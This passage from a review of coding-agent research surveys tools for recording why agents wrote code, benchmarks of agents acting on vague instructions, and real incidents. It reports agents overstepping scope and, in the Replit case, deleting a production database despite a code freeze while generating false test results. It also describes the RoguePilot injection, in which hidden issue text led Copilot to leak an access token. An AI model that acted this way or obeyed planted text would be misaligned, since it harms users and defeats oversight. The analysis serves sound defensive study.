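Several groups have built or proposed tools that save more of the agent's work than a pull request description does, for people to look up later. The tools differ mostly in what they record as the reason for a piece of code, such as the agent's reasoning text, a failed test, or the conversation in which a developer asked for the change. For the login system, a practical test is whether a reviewer can select the line that turns off certificate checks and find out where it came from.

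### Comparing the agent's plan with the project's rules

Tests and diffs can both miss a change that works but breaks the design of the system around it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) calls the build-up of such changes "agentic entropy" and proposes a remedy, process-oriented explainability, which has three parts:

1. A person writes the project's design rules in a form that software can read.
2. Monitoring software sits between the agent and its tools. It captures each file operation and command, the result, and the reasoning text that the agent wrote around it.
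3. The system arranges these steps in a graph, with links from earlier steps to later ones. A "deviation detector" compares the intent stated at each step with the rules and flags conflicts. The reviewer reads the graph alongside the diff.

In the paper's example, a web application has a rule that all database access must go through one module, the data-access layer. A user asks an agent to "add a caching layer to speed up the product catalog". The agent finds the code that answers catalogue requests and adds a cache, a store of recent results in memory. To fill the cache, it writes a database query into the request-handling code, which bypasses the data-access layer. The program compiles, passes its tests and responds faster. The diff shows only a new import and a query call, which look harmless to anyone who isn't thinking of the rule.

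Under the proposed framework, the rule is already in the machine-readable list. The monitor captures the agent's plan, which includes querying the database directly from the request-handling code to reduce latency. The detector finds that this conflicts with the rule, and the graph flags the step for a reviewer.

Much of the benefit here comes from writing the rule down. A conventional check that forbids request-handling code from importing the database library would catch the same change without the agent's recorded reasoning. The captured plan adds the agent's stated motive, which could help a reviewer decide whether to allow an exception or ask for a different fix.

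The example also depends on the agent's reasoning being unusually explicit. Suppose it had said only "fill the cache from the product table". That intention breaks no rule, so a detector that reads stated intentions would miss the forbidden query in the code. The planted-hint experiments showed that models often leave real influences out of their reasoning, and a graph built from that reasoning has the same gaps. The graph may even make the gaps harder to notice, because boxes and arrows look like a record of causes. The paper calls its display a "causal reasoning graph", but the monitor observes only the order of events and the agent's description of them.

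The framework also allows a direct check of the proposed code against the rules. Both this check and a check on the captured commands would still work if the agent's reasoning were incomplete or misleading.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* offers a framework and an illustration. It predicts a "medium" gain in understanding for professional developers and a high one for people who vibe code, but includes no user study to measure either. A good test it suggests is whether a reviewer can independently reconstruct the main steps in the graph. The paper treats failure as a sign of growing cognitive debt.

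### Test failures as reasons

A failed test is a reason for a change that the model doesn't have to report. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, built a coding agent that stores such failures next to the code they affected. It works in a loop:

1. A model writes a program from a description of the problem.
2. A model reads the program and writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
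3. The system runs the tests.
4. For each failure, a model receives the failure message and the code, and returns revised code with an explanation of what went wrong.
5. The system compares the old and new versions. It marks replaced snippets as disabled, adds the new ones, and links each changed snippet to the test, the failure message, the round number and the model's explanation.

The loop ends when every test passes or after six rounds. Each snippet has a short text key that sets its place in the file. The system can always create a new key between two existing ones, so inserting a snippet doesn't change the keys around it. To rebuild the file as it stood at round *r*, the system takes every snippet with created_round ≤ *r* whose disabled_round is empty or greater than *r*, and sorts them by key.

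The reader sees the code in a browser, coloured by how often each part changed, and can hover over a line to read its history. In the login system, the history of a line that rejects used codes might include a failed test in which the same code worked twice. The history also preserves mistakes that an agent fixes before saving its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that earlier measurements of errors in AI-written code can't detect these mistakes.

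The tool that ran the test writes the failure message directly to the database, so the model cannot reword it. The explanation stored beside it deserves less weight because the model wrote it.

An accurate record of a failure can still be a poor explanation. Models wrote the tests, and some of the tests had the wrong expected output. The agent discovered this only when a fix for one test broke others that had passed, so a bad test can appear in the history as the reason for a change. The system also links a failure to every snippet that changed during the repair, and Alssadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may only be formatting.

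A failure doesn't determine the repair either. In one of the paper's case studies, a calculator program failed a test of the order of arithmetic operations. The repair model replaced Python's built-in evaluation function with a new 32-line parser, partly because of a security rule the model itself had introduced. Someone who saw only the failed test would not know about that rule.

Most snippets have no failure record. Across 30 small Python tasks, with Grok-3-beta writing the code and DeepSeek-V3 the tests, an average of 30% of snippets had one. Ten of the tasks used all six rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash doing both jobs on 20 tasks, the average was 21%. A missing record shows only that no test caused a change, though Alssadi and colleagues interpret it to mean that the model got the snippet right the first time. If the first draft of the login system turned off certificate checks and no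 test checked for this, that line would have no failure record.

The paper calls its case studies illustrative, and they don't match its results tables. In the calculator study, six rounds changed 53.7% of the lines, but in the tables, 0% of snippets changed with Gemini and 25% with the other pair of models. There was no user study, so it's unknown whether the histories help anyone understand a program.

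### Turning a trace into an explanation

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested explanations on people. He ran a GPT-4 agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and collected 32 failed runs. His system categorizes each failure, then produces a flowchart of the run, a written explanation, a description of a small change that would have made the run succeed, and recommended fixes.

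The study had 20 participants. Ten were developers with up to five years of experience, and ten worked in roles such as product management, design and data annotation. Each person examined three failures, one as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot of their choice, and one with the output of Joshi's system.

| | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Joshi's system |
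|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Others: minutes to understand the failure | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Reviewers also rated the developers' proposed fixes 2.6 out of 5 with the raw trace, 3.4 with the chatbot and 4.3 with the system. A raw trace seems to be a poor explanation for most people, even if it contains all the relevant events. The chatbot produced much of the improvement in accuracy, which is encouraging for teams that don't want to build a special tool.

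The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. The figure of 73% higher accuracy in proposing fixes appears in the abstract but not in the results table. In the discussion, Joshi attributes 43.8% of failures to planning, but the paper's count includes only one planning failure out of 32. In 18 of the failures, the agent reached its limit on steps without progress, which Joshi had deliberately set as low as one or two in some runs. Explaining that an agent ran out of steps is much easier than explaining why it chose an insecure design.

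The paper also doesn't report how people performed when the system's explanation was wrong. Its classifier put 26 of the 32 failures in the right category, so errors were fairly common. The developers' average confidence rose from 3.2 out of 7 with the raw trace to 6.1 with the system, and a confident reader may be less likely to check the trace.

One response to this problem is to attach evidence to every claim. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose an Explanation Agent that answers a reviewer's questions about a pull request. Its answers would point to exact places in a "diff-map", a version of the diff organised by functions and classes. Other agents would examine the change beforehand and pair each finding with a confidence level and a file path, line number or measurement. One of them would run the code in an isolated environment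 and return the logs. The summary would show the reviewer any conflicts between findings.

This is a vision paper with a conceptual design. A pointer to a line makes a claim easier to check, but the claim can still be false. The model that reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in Li and colleagues' security test could have cited the right lines and still misdescribed what they did. Reviewers would still have to follow the links, and those with 15 minutes per pull request may not do so.

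Summaries can also omit decisions that someone later needs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of one team's session logs "abbreviated or obscured" the agent's actual decision-making. The team suggests instructing the agent in AGENTS.md to preserve critical decisions and key prompts. That may help, but the agent still decides what counts as critical, so it seems sensible to keep the original log too.

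### Reasons that people wrote down

Some of the reasons behind older code are in discussions between people. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 63 commits from five open-source Java projects, none later than 2021. They read the related commit messages, issue reports, pull requests, reviews and code comments, and labelled the sentences that gave reasons. They found the goal of the change for 61 commits, but the need behind it for only 34 and the alternatives developers had considered for only 9.

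One commit message says that the project is dropping support for ALPN, a feature that web clients use to agree on a protocol with a server, but doesn't give a reason. The linked issues give the reason, a bug in Android 4.4 that made the feature crash, and record the workarounds the developers considered.

Sun and colleagues' tool, Argus, automates this search. A model finds sentences in the linked material that state a goal, a need or an alternative, and writes a short summary of each. On 50 commits not used to develop the prompts, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were correct. For alternatives, it was right in 8 of 52 cases. These errors carried over into the summaries, which sometimes gave reasons that the researchers' own reading didn't support.

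Twelve programmers then read the summaries for unfamiliar commits. In 29 of 35 ratings, they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reason for the change. These ratings are opinions, since nobody timed the participants or tested their understanding. One participant complained that a summary didn't match the commit at all. Three wanted to see where each reason came from. Argus already stores those links, so showing them to readers should be easy.

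Argus can find the reason for a decision only if somebody wrote it in a place the tool searches. When a developer and an agent choose authenticator apps over text messages, their reasons may appear only in their chat. If the agent also writes the pull request description, Argus would be summarising the agent's account of its own work.

*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed to preserve that chat. It integrates with the developer's editor, the agent and Git, the system most projects use to store their code's history. The tool groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting edits. The grouping matters because the last prompt is often something like "go ahead", which means nothing without the plan. A reader can click a line in the editor to see the whole exchange and any earlier ones that changed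 that line.

The grouping is partly guesswork. For Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot takes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files, so it could include an unrelated question or miss a decision made six prompts earlier. The developer can also export an exchange as a decision record. Tracybot fills in the prompts, options and choice, but leaves the reasons and consequences for a person to write.

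This is better evidence of what the developer wanted than a summary the agent writes afterwards. For the certificate line, it might show that nobody asked to turn the checks off. But the stored exchange contains only prompts, replies and edits, not the web pages the agent read, so a reviewer would still need the harness's log to find the help page.

Albu and colleagues' evaluation covers only first impressions, since none of the participants used the tool themselves. They demonstrated it to a focus group of seven and showed screenshots to 24 survey participants, 19 of whom had at most two years of professional experience. Twenty-one of the 24 survey participants rated the grouping at least 4 on a six-point scale for how clearly it represented the developer's intent.

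### Shared formats for provenance

If every agent stores its history differently, a reviewer needs a different tool for each one. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, proposes a common format for recording code's provenance, meaning where it came from. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams, and the consultancy placed the format in its "Assess" category in April 2026.

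A record in this format lists files and ranges of lines. For each range, it can show whether a person, an AI or both wrote the lines, and it can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. To trace a line, a tool uses the version-control system to find the commit that last changed it. The tool then finds the record for that commit and looks for the range that contains the line.

Much of this information is optional. A valid record needs only a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files, and the specification's smallest example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file. Two tools could therefore both follow the standard even if only one let a reviewer find the prompt. The specification explicitly excludes assessment of code quality.

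A label saying that code is machine-generated can, alone, change how people review it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that code was generated, they searched and verified more, and their repairs improved. A label may lose this effect if nearly every change carries it. The benefit of adding a full prompt history is less clear. Participants in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) wanted help telling generated code from their own, but disagreed about whether an interaction history would change how they reviewed.

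Auditors are also concerned about whether somebody has altered the record. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for messages, tool calls and reasoning text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Digital signatures would make later changes detectable. A signature can show that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the recorder captured every action or that the reasoning text was faithful when the model wrote it. Slides presented to the IETF therefore overstate what the format can do when they describe it as cryptographic proof that recorded behaviour equals actual behaviour.

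### Secrets in stored prompts and traces

The more complete a record is, the more sensitive material it is likely to contain. In the login example, the mail server's password appears in a full log of tool results and in any stored reply where the agent quoted the configuration file. A failure message can also reveal private data if the test ran on real customer records.

Where a tool stores session records matters because Git copies a project's history to everyone who downloads it, and deleting a password from one copy leaves it in the others. Git AI, which links AI-written lines to the sessions that produced them, has stored those sessions outside Git since version 1.0.0 to keep personal data and secrets out of the project history. It also scans and redacts them. The sessions can stay on the developer's machine or go to a store that the team controls, where the team can limit who reads them.

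Agent Note keeps prompts and responses in Git notes, pieces of text attached to a commit. This avoids sending them to a hosted service, but anyone who receives the notes can read the conversation. Tracybot also uses Git notes. It keeps its full set of snapshots on the developer's machine and shares only snapshots of files that the developer commits, so private experiments and uncommitted configuration files stay local. This filter works on files, so it would not remove a password pasted into a prompt. Albu and colleagues describe no scan of the conversations for secrets, and they leave rules about access to the conversations for future work. Some of their survey participants also worried that companies could use such records to monitor developers.

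These precautions show that toolmakers take the risk seriously, but not how often stored traces leak or how many secrets a scanner misses. A team could test the scanner by planting fake credentials in a session and searching the stored record for them.

Shared formats don't automatically protect sensitive data. *Agent Trace* leaves storage to each tool and has no section on privacy or redaction. A related IETF draft would put agent sessions in vCon, an existing format for conversation records, and use vCon's rules for redacting records and managing them over their lifetime. IETF slides give the example of removing one piece of reasoning that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace.

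Redaction is harder to combine with signatures. If one signature covers the whole record, removing any entry invalidates it, so somebody must re-sign the edited version or the format must protect each entry separately. An auditor would also want to know that something is missing and who removed it.

The simplest protection is to store less. gitvow, a small tool its makers have used only in an internal trial, adds to each commit one redacted line stating the developer's intent in their own words, and never puts the transcript in Git. For the login system, that line would probably be safe to share, but a reviewer would learn nothing about the help page from it.

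## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a loosely worded objective?

A stored prompt preserves the developer's words, but those words may not make clear what the developer wants. Suppose the new login system has been live for a month and the developer types "clean up the old deployments". The company has several deployments, or running copies of a program, that could count as old, and the developer hasn't specified which to remove or what removing them involves.

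### One request, many readings

The agent lists the running copies and finds five candidates:

| Deployment | Why it might count as old | What removing it would do | Did the developer mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview copies for pull requests merged last month | Nobody has opened them for weeks | Free some memory | Yes |
| The staging copy, for testing before a release | It runs last month's version | Stop tomorrow's tests | No |
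| The previous production release | The new system replaced it | Remove the quickest way to undo a bad release | No |
| Login v1 | It has "v1" in its name | Lock out customers whose phone app still uses it | No |
| Another team's reporting service | Nobody has changed it since 2024 | Break that team's reports | No |

The agent also has to choose whether to stop a deployment, delete it but keep its stored data, or delete the data too. Five candidate deployments give 31 possible combinations of targets, and the three operations bring the total to 93 readings. Most are implausible, but a sensible new colleague might choose any of half a dozen. The developer authorised the removal of the preview copies but may not have thought about their data.

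An agent might narrow the choice by sorting the deployments by age, searching for names containing "old" or "v1", or reusing the 30-day limit from a 2024 cleanup script. Each method will often match what the developer meant, but the agent still hasn't confirmed it.

A developer can reject a chatbot's suggestion to delete login v1, but an agent that makes the same guess and runs the command locks customers out before anyone reviews it. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong, *L* the time lost if it is, and *c* the time it takes to ask. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*. If a question takes the developer two minutes, a bad suggestion that wastes ten minutes justifies asking only when the chance of error is above 20%, while a bad deletion that takes two working days to repair justifies it above about 0.2%. An agent that executes its guesses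 should therefore ask far more readily than a chatbot, especially when the mistake would be hard to undo.

### Removing the details on purpose

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents behave this way, using 69 tasks from operations work, which keeps software running once it is written. Typical tasks are deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

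For every task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and derived 31 variants by substituting words along three scales:

- Intent has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the others strip away context and add hints that the system is in production.
- Target has four levels. The clearest gives the object's unique name, and the others use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
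- Blast radius has two levels. The operation lands either on a contained surface or on a shared production one, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

Each task has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across the 32 versions, so any change in behaviour should come from the wording. The scales match three kinds of information that a standard from NIST, the US standards institute, requires a system to have before it authorises a request: the action, the object and the environment.

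The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmations switched off. Each task defined which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone, and a program used these two sets to compare the environment before and after the run. It recorded a *wrong target* if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object, and *overscope* if the action went further than the task required. Ji and colleagues call a run with either violation an overstep. In a safe success, the agent performs the intended action without either violation. In the deployment example, deleting login v1 would be a wrong target, while deleting the right preview copies along with data the developer wanted to keep would be overscope.

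The study covered three models and three harnesses, in five combinations:

| Agent | Safe success | Overstep | Oversteps as a share of runs where it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
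| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract says that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated a boundary, but that counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs the range is 27.0–46.3%, which is still high. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most boundary violations, because it nearly always acted. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would probably have ranked it first.

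Agents failed more often because of a vague target than because of vague intent. When the instruction named the object uniquely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, 8.6% were, and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Making the intent vague reduced safe successes from 50.9% of actions to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent can work out a poorly worded action if it knows which object the user means, but otherwise has nothing to apply the action to.

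Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained surfaces and 64.0% on shared production ones. By the arithmetic above, an agent should stop to ask at a lower chance of error when the possible loss is larger, so this may be the most worrying result in the paper. It fits with the overscope rates, which ran from 14.4% to 37.6%, depending on the kind of task, when the task changed a single bounded object such as a ticket or a build folder. The rates reached 59.8% for deployments and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where a setting tends to affect more than the object in the request.

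Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The outcome rates add up to between 115% and 121% when they include the share of runs in which the agent did nothing that counted. The paper also gives the number of infrastructure and monitoring tasks as seven in one place and three in another. Each task accepts only one action as correct, so a defensible alternative counts against the agent. Haiku and Codex-mini are their makers' small, cheap models, and larger ones may be more careful. These problems are unlikely to explain a fall from 67.9% to 8.6%, but the rates don't predict how often accidents would happen at real companies, where people confirm some commands and often know which deployment is which.

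### Planning cannot supply a missing fact

These results bear on the claim in the review *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) that planning makes agents robust to ambiguity. The review's outline of an agent's working loop has no step for asking the user questions, although it says elsewhere that agents may ask for clarification before they act. The loop includes tests, but they don't fill that gap, because a command can delete the wrong deployment without an error.

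Planning resolves some ambiguity. An agent that decides to check traffic before deleting anything could discover that login v1 still has users, but it can't discover a preference that the developer never wrote down. Planning may even make the agent's guess about that preference harder to see, because it turns a vague request into a list of precise steps.

Ji and colleagues let their agents explore the environment before acting, but most of the agents' actions on the vaguest targets were still wrong. This is strong evidence against the claim as a general statement. The experiment included no vibe coding tools, so it doesn't show whether agents at least cope better than those tools, as Sapkota and colleagues also claim. A chatbot might guess just as badly, but a person would have to run the command it suggested.

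### Existing code fills the gaps

When a programming request leaves a choice open, the surrounding code often determines which option the agent picks. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured this in 5,625 runs with two Claude models in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex. In the main experiment, the agent had to add a feature to a small task-management web application. Each set of runs left one detail open, such as whether a task's identifier appears as the number 1 or the text "1", and hidden tests accepted either version.

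If the project contained no comparable code, all four agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. If all six existing features did the opposite, the agents followed them instead, again in 359 of 360 runs. They did so partly because the prompt told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. But what they treated as the convention depended heavily on where the examples were. Agents followed three example files for the same kind of object in 347 of 360 runs, but followed three files for a neighbouring kind in only 13 of 360. In one setting, moving a single example from one file to another increased the number of runs in which agents followed it from 0 to 11 out of 15.

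When a developer doesn't specify a detail, the agent will therefore often follow whatever the nearest file does. Usually the developer would want this, since consistent code is easier to maintain. But the code doesn't show whether an earlier choice was deliberate. If the old login module wrote its log to an unprotected text file, an agent asked for audit logging may well do the same. Zhu and colleagues tested only choices where both options were acceptable, so how readily agents copy an insecure precedent is still unknown.

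An explicit instruction can override precedent in existing code. In 60 runs where every existing feature contradicted the desired choice, agents made that choice 59 times when a written rule named it and gave it priority over existing code. They made it 38 times when given a code example without the rule, and never when given neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 of its runs on identifiers, while OpenAI's gpt-6-sol followed it in all 15. An example alone seems to act as one more precedent, so the agent still has to decide which to follow.

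### Do agents ask?

In Ji and colleagues' study, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the harness. Much of the difference came from the model, since Haiku asked often in both harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a plan. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but they didn't test this.

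Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but they didn't ask steadily more as the intent became vaguer. Claude Code's questions peaked at 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness and fell to 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues explain this by arguing that an agent missing a target can easily ask for it ("which of these three?"), while an agent given a very vague aim has nothing definite to ask about. Agents may also have nothing definite to ask when an action is merely dangerous, which may be why blast radius had so little effect.

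Asking well is a separate skill from deciding to ask. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 short programming problems and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, make each one ambiguous in three ways:

- It removed the goal. "Return the sum of all even numbers" became a request to write a function to "process" a list.
- It removed a constraint. A request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string became a request for any palindrome using that string.
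- It replaced a precise term with a vague one. "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "organize the list of items based on the 'id'".

Human reviewers checked the results, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. Eleven models and agents then questioned a simulated user, a script that recognised keywords in a question and returned the matching detail. These are five of the eleven:

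| Agent | Missing details it noticed in its first reply | Missing details it recovered over a dialogue | Average turn at which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 66.1% | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.9% | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.2% | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 58.8% | 39.6% | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 53.5% | 38.5% | 1.60 |

The best agents eventually recovered nearly everything, which suggests they have the ability. The gap between GPT5-Coder and GPT-5 inside the Aider harness again suggests the surrounding software matters. But the system prompt told every agent to ask about ambiguous instructions and not to guess, so ClarEval can't show whether they would have asked without being told to. Some results are also puzzling. GPT5-Coder's questions covered 87% of the key points in a first reply but only 53% over a whole dialogue, which one would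 expect to cover at least as much.

Li, Wu and Chang also measured how much worse a model does when it doesn't ask for missing details. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems when it had the details and 8.9% when it had to write code straight from the ambiguous versions. Most users would see a smaller gap. The tests checked for one hidden meaning, and no programmer could infer "sum the even numbers" from "process them", whereas real requests usually come with a project that rules out some readings. When the information is missing from both the request and the project, even a better programmer has to ask for it.

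### When the instruction was clear

Ambiguous instructions don't explain the best-known accidental deletion of 2025. In July, Replit's coding agent was working on a project for SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025), the agent reportedly deleted the production database, created 4,000 fictional users and generated false test results. It did so despite a code freeze (an order to stop making changes) and other instructions that the user had repeated "11 times in ALL CAPS".

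Ji and colleagues list the Replit case among the incidents behind their benchmark and call underspecified instructions one of the core causes of such events. That seems wrong for Replit. No reasonable reading of a code freeze permits deleting the production database, even if it's arguable whether the freeze also covers small changes to data. The agent had a clear prohibition in its context and violated it. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, because the user had already given the answer.

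The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment". Navneet and Chandra warn that such language encourages people to trust a tool as if it had human understanding. An agent's account of its own work is also poor evidence of what caused a failure. The false test results don't establish that the agent was trying to hide anything, although Navneet and Chandra say it was. Their claims about the surrounding failures are better supported. The company hadn't separated the experimental tool from live systems, had given it more permissions than it needed, and didn't require anyone to confirm critical operations.

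Ji and colleagues treat a 2026 deletion at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses rely on, as a case of missing scope. In their account, which cites the AI Incident Database, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The agent instead deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups, disrupting the rental businesses. An instruction such as "do not touch production" might have prevented this, but Replit's agent violated a prohibition at least as clear. Both agents could also delete live data, which is a problem of permissions as well as wording.

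The same paper cites a 2026 Futurism story about a man who asked Claude to "organize" his wife's computer and lost her family photos. The tool was Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work rather than programming, but the request was as loosely worded as any in the experiments. ClarEval also uses "organize" to make a sorting task ambiguous, but in a coding exercise a wrong interpretation only produces a list in the wrong order.

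### What a clearer request costs

The simplest remedy is to name the target. The developer could write "delete the preview deployments for pull requests 212, 215 and 220, keep their data, and change nothing else". Ji and colleagues recommend this, and their results support it better than any other change to the request. But the developer has to look up the names, and part of an agent's appeal is not having to do that. Someone who vibe codes may not know that login v1 exists. Naming the target is also not enough by itself. Averaged over all levels of intent and blast radius, nearly a third of the agents' actions overstepped even when the object was uniquely named.

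An agent can look up the relevant facts before it asks a clarifying question, and a good question includes what it found: "Login v1 had 3,100 requests yesterday. Should I leave it running?" But questions interrupt people, and agents often run in the background, so a job may wait for hours until somebody notices. An agent that asks five two-minute questions on each of 20 jobs a day takes more than three hours of a developer's time. If most of those questions are unnecessary, the developer will probably stop reading them carefully or tell the agent to stop asking.

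Li, Wu and Chang put a price on slow questioning with a score called efficiency-adjusted recall:

EAR = (1/|P|) × Σ 1/log₂(t + 1)

P is the set of missing details, the sum runs over the details the agent recovered, and *t* is the turn in which it recovered each one. A detail recovered in the first turn counts fully, one in the second counts 0.63, and one in the third counts 0.5. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered about 64% of the missing details, but their approximate scores were 0.365 and 0.456 respectively, because Qwen2.5-Coder took more turns. It tended to ask one question, wait for the answer, and then ask another, whereas GPT5-Coder grouped its questions. The score does not penalise irrelevant questions, so an agent could add ten pointless ones to its first message without lowering its score.

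Cutting needless questions without losing necessary ones is hard. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT generates several programs from the same request and asks about points where they behave differently, which leads to many unnecessary questions. The paper's own method is designed to keep only the questions whose answers matter. With a limit of five questions, it best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones among the four methods compared, on all four models tested.

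Users may also be unable to answer a relevant question. A developer who doesn't know what a session token is can't usefully say how long one should last. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this problem, as well as which kinds of missing information most affect success across 700 underspecified programming tasks. Most tests avoid the problem. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for instance, the agent must question a simulated client before it can start building. The client answers from a complete set of requirements, which few real clients have, and another agent checks each reply.

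Writing requirements down in advance avoids repeated questions. Zhu and colleagues' priority rule worked in all 60 runs when they put it in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. In four real open-source projects, it raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. For deployments, a rule in the file could limit cleanup to preview copies and exclude stored data. But somebody has to foresee the problem, write the rule and keep it current. Instruction files can also grow very long, and the experiment doesn't show whether a rule works as well when it is one of hundreds.

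A good record on style choices also isn't enough to trust an agent with deletions. Zero failures in 60 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. That rate would be tolerable for the format of an identifier but terrible for a ban on deleting production data, like the one the Replit agent was under. People can use a written rule to tell an agent what they want, but the rule can't block the agent from doing something else.

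An agent can also show its plan first and let the developer decide whether it should go ahead, but this only helps if the plan is specific. "Remove outdated deployments" is as ambiguous as the request, whereas a list of the exact deployments, what the agent will do to each and what will happen to their data would let the developer spot login v1 in a few seconds. Showing a plan adds a pause and more reading to every job, and people may approve it without reading it. None of these experiments measured how many oversteps such a list would prevent. Ji and colleagues count a run that ends in a plan or a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) as a silent failure, because the agent neither finished the job nor asked a question. But when a deletion has several possible targets, a dry run that names each one seems like one of the better outcomes.

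## How can text written by outsiders redirect a coding agent?

A developer can word a request perfectly and still lose control of the job, because the model also reads text that other people wrote. Suppose the developer tells an agent to delete three named preview deployments and change nothing else. While checking the deployments' logs, the agent reads a line in which an outsider tells it to copy the company's passwords to a website. If the model obeys, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect because the text came through a file rather than from the person typing.

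### Why the model can't tell who is in charge

The context is a single sequence of text containing the toolmaker's instructions (S), the user's request (U) and any outside material (R). The model uses all of it to compute how likely each possible continuation is:

P(next step | S, U, R)

An attacker who controls part of the text a coding agent's model reads can change the model's output. The harness labels each part of that text by source, and toolmakers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are just more text in the same sequence, and the right wording can overcome the training. Nothing in the model's computation checks whether the person who wrote a sentence had the authority to give instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces the problem to instructions and data passing through the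 same pathway.

Websites once had a similar problem. If a site pasted a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor could type a command in place of a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats a name as a command.

That solution is hard to apply to coding agents, because developers often want an agent to follow what it reads. A project's README file may give the command that runs its tests, and an agent that refused to act on anything in a file couldn't run them. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

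The harm depends on what the agent can do. A stranger who comments on a public project cannot access a developer's laptop, but the developer's agent can, usually with the same permissions as the developer. Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### From a bug report to a stolen key

RoguePilot, a flaw that the security company Orca found in GitHub's tools, shows the whole path from planted text to harm. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes it. In outline:

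1. An attacker posts an issue, which is a public bug report or request, on a GitHub project. Part of it is hidden text that GitHub stores but doesn't display.
2. A developer opens an online programming environment directly from the issue.
3. GitHub Copilot automatically receives the issue's full description as a prompt, including the hidden part.
4. Following the hidden instructions, Copilot uses its tools to read a file that contains an access token, a digital key to the project.
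5. The token goes to the attacker's server, and the attacker can use it to take control of the project.

In the RoguePilot demonstration, the developer never typed a request, and each tool call looked like ordinary programming work. Reading the issue on the screen wouldn't have revealed the hidden text, but a log of the model's full input would have contained it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since patched the vulnerability.

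### Six ways in

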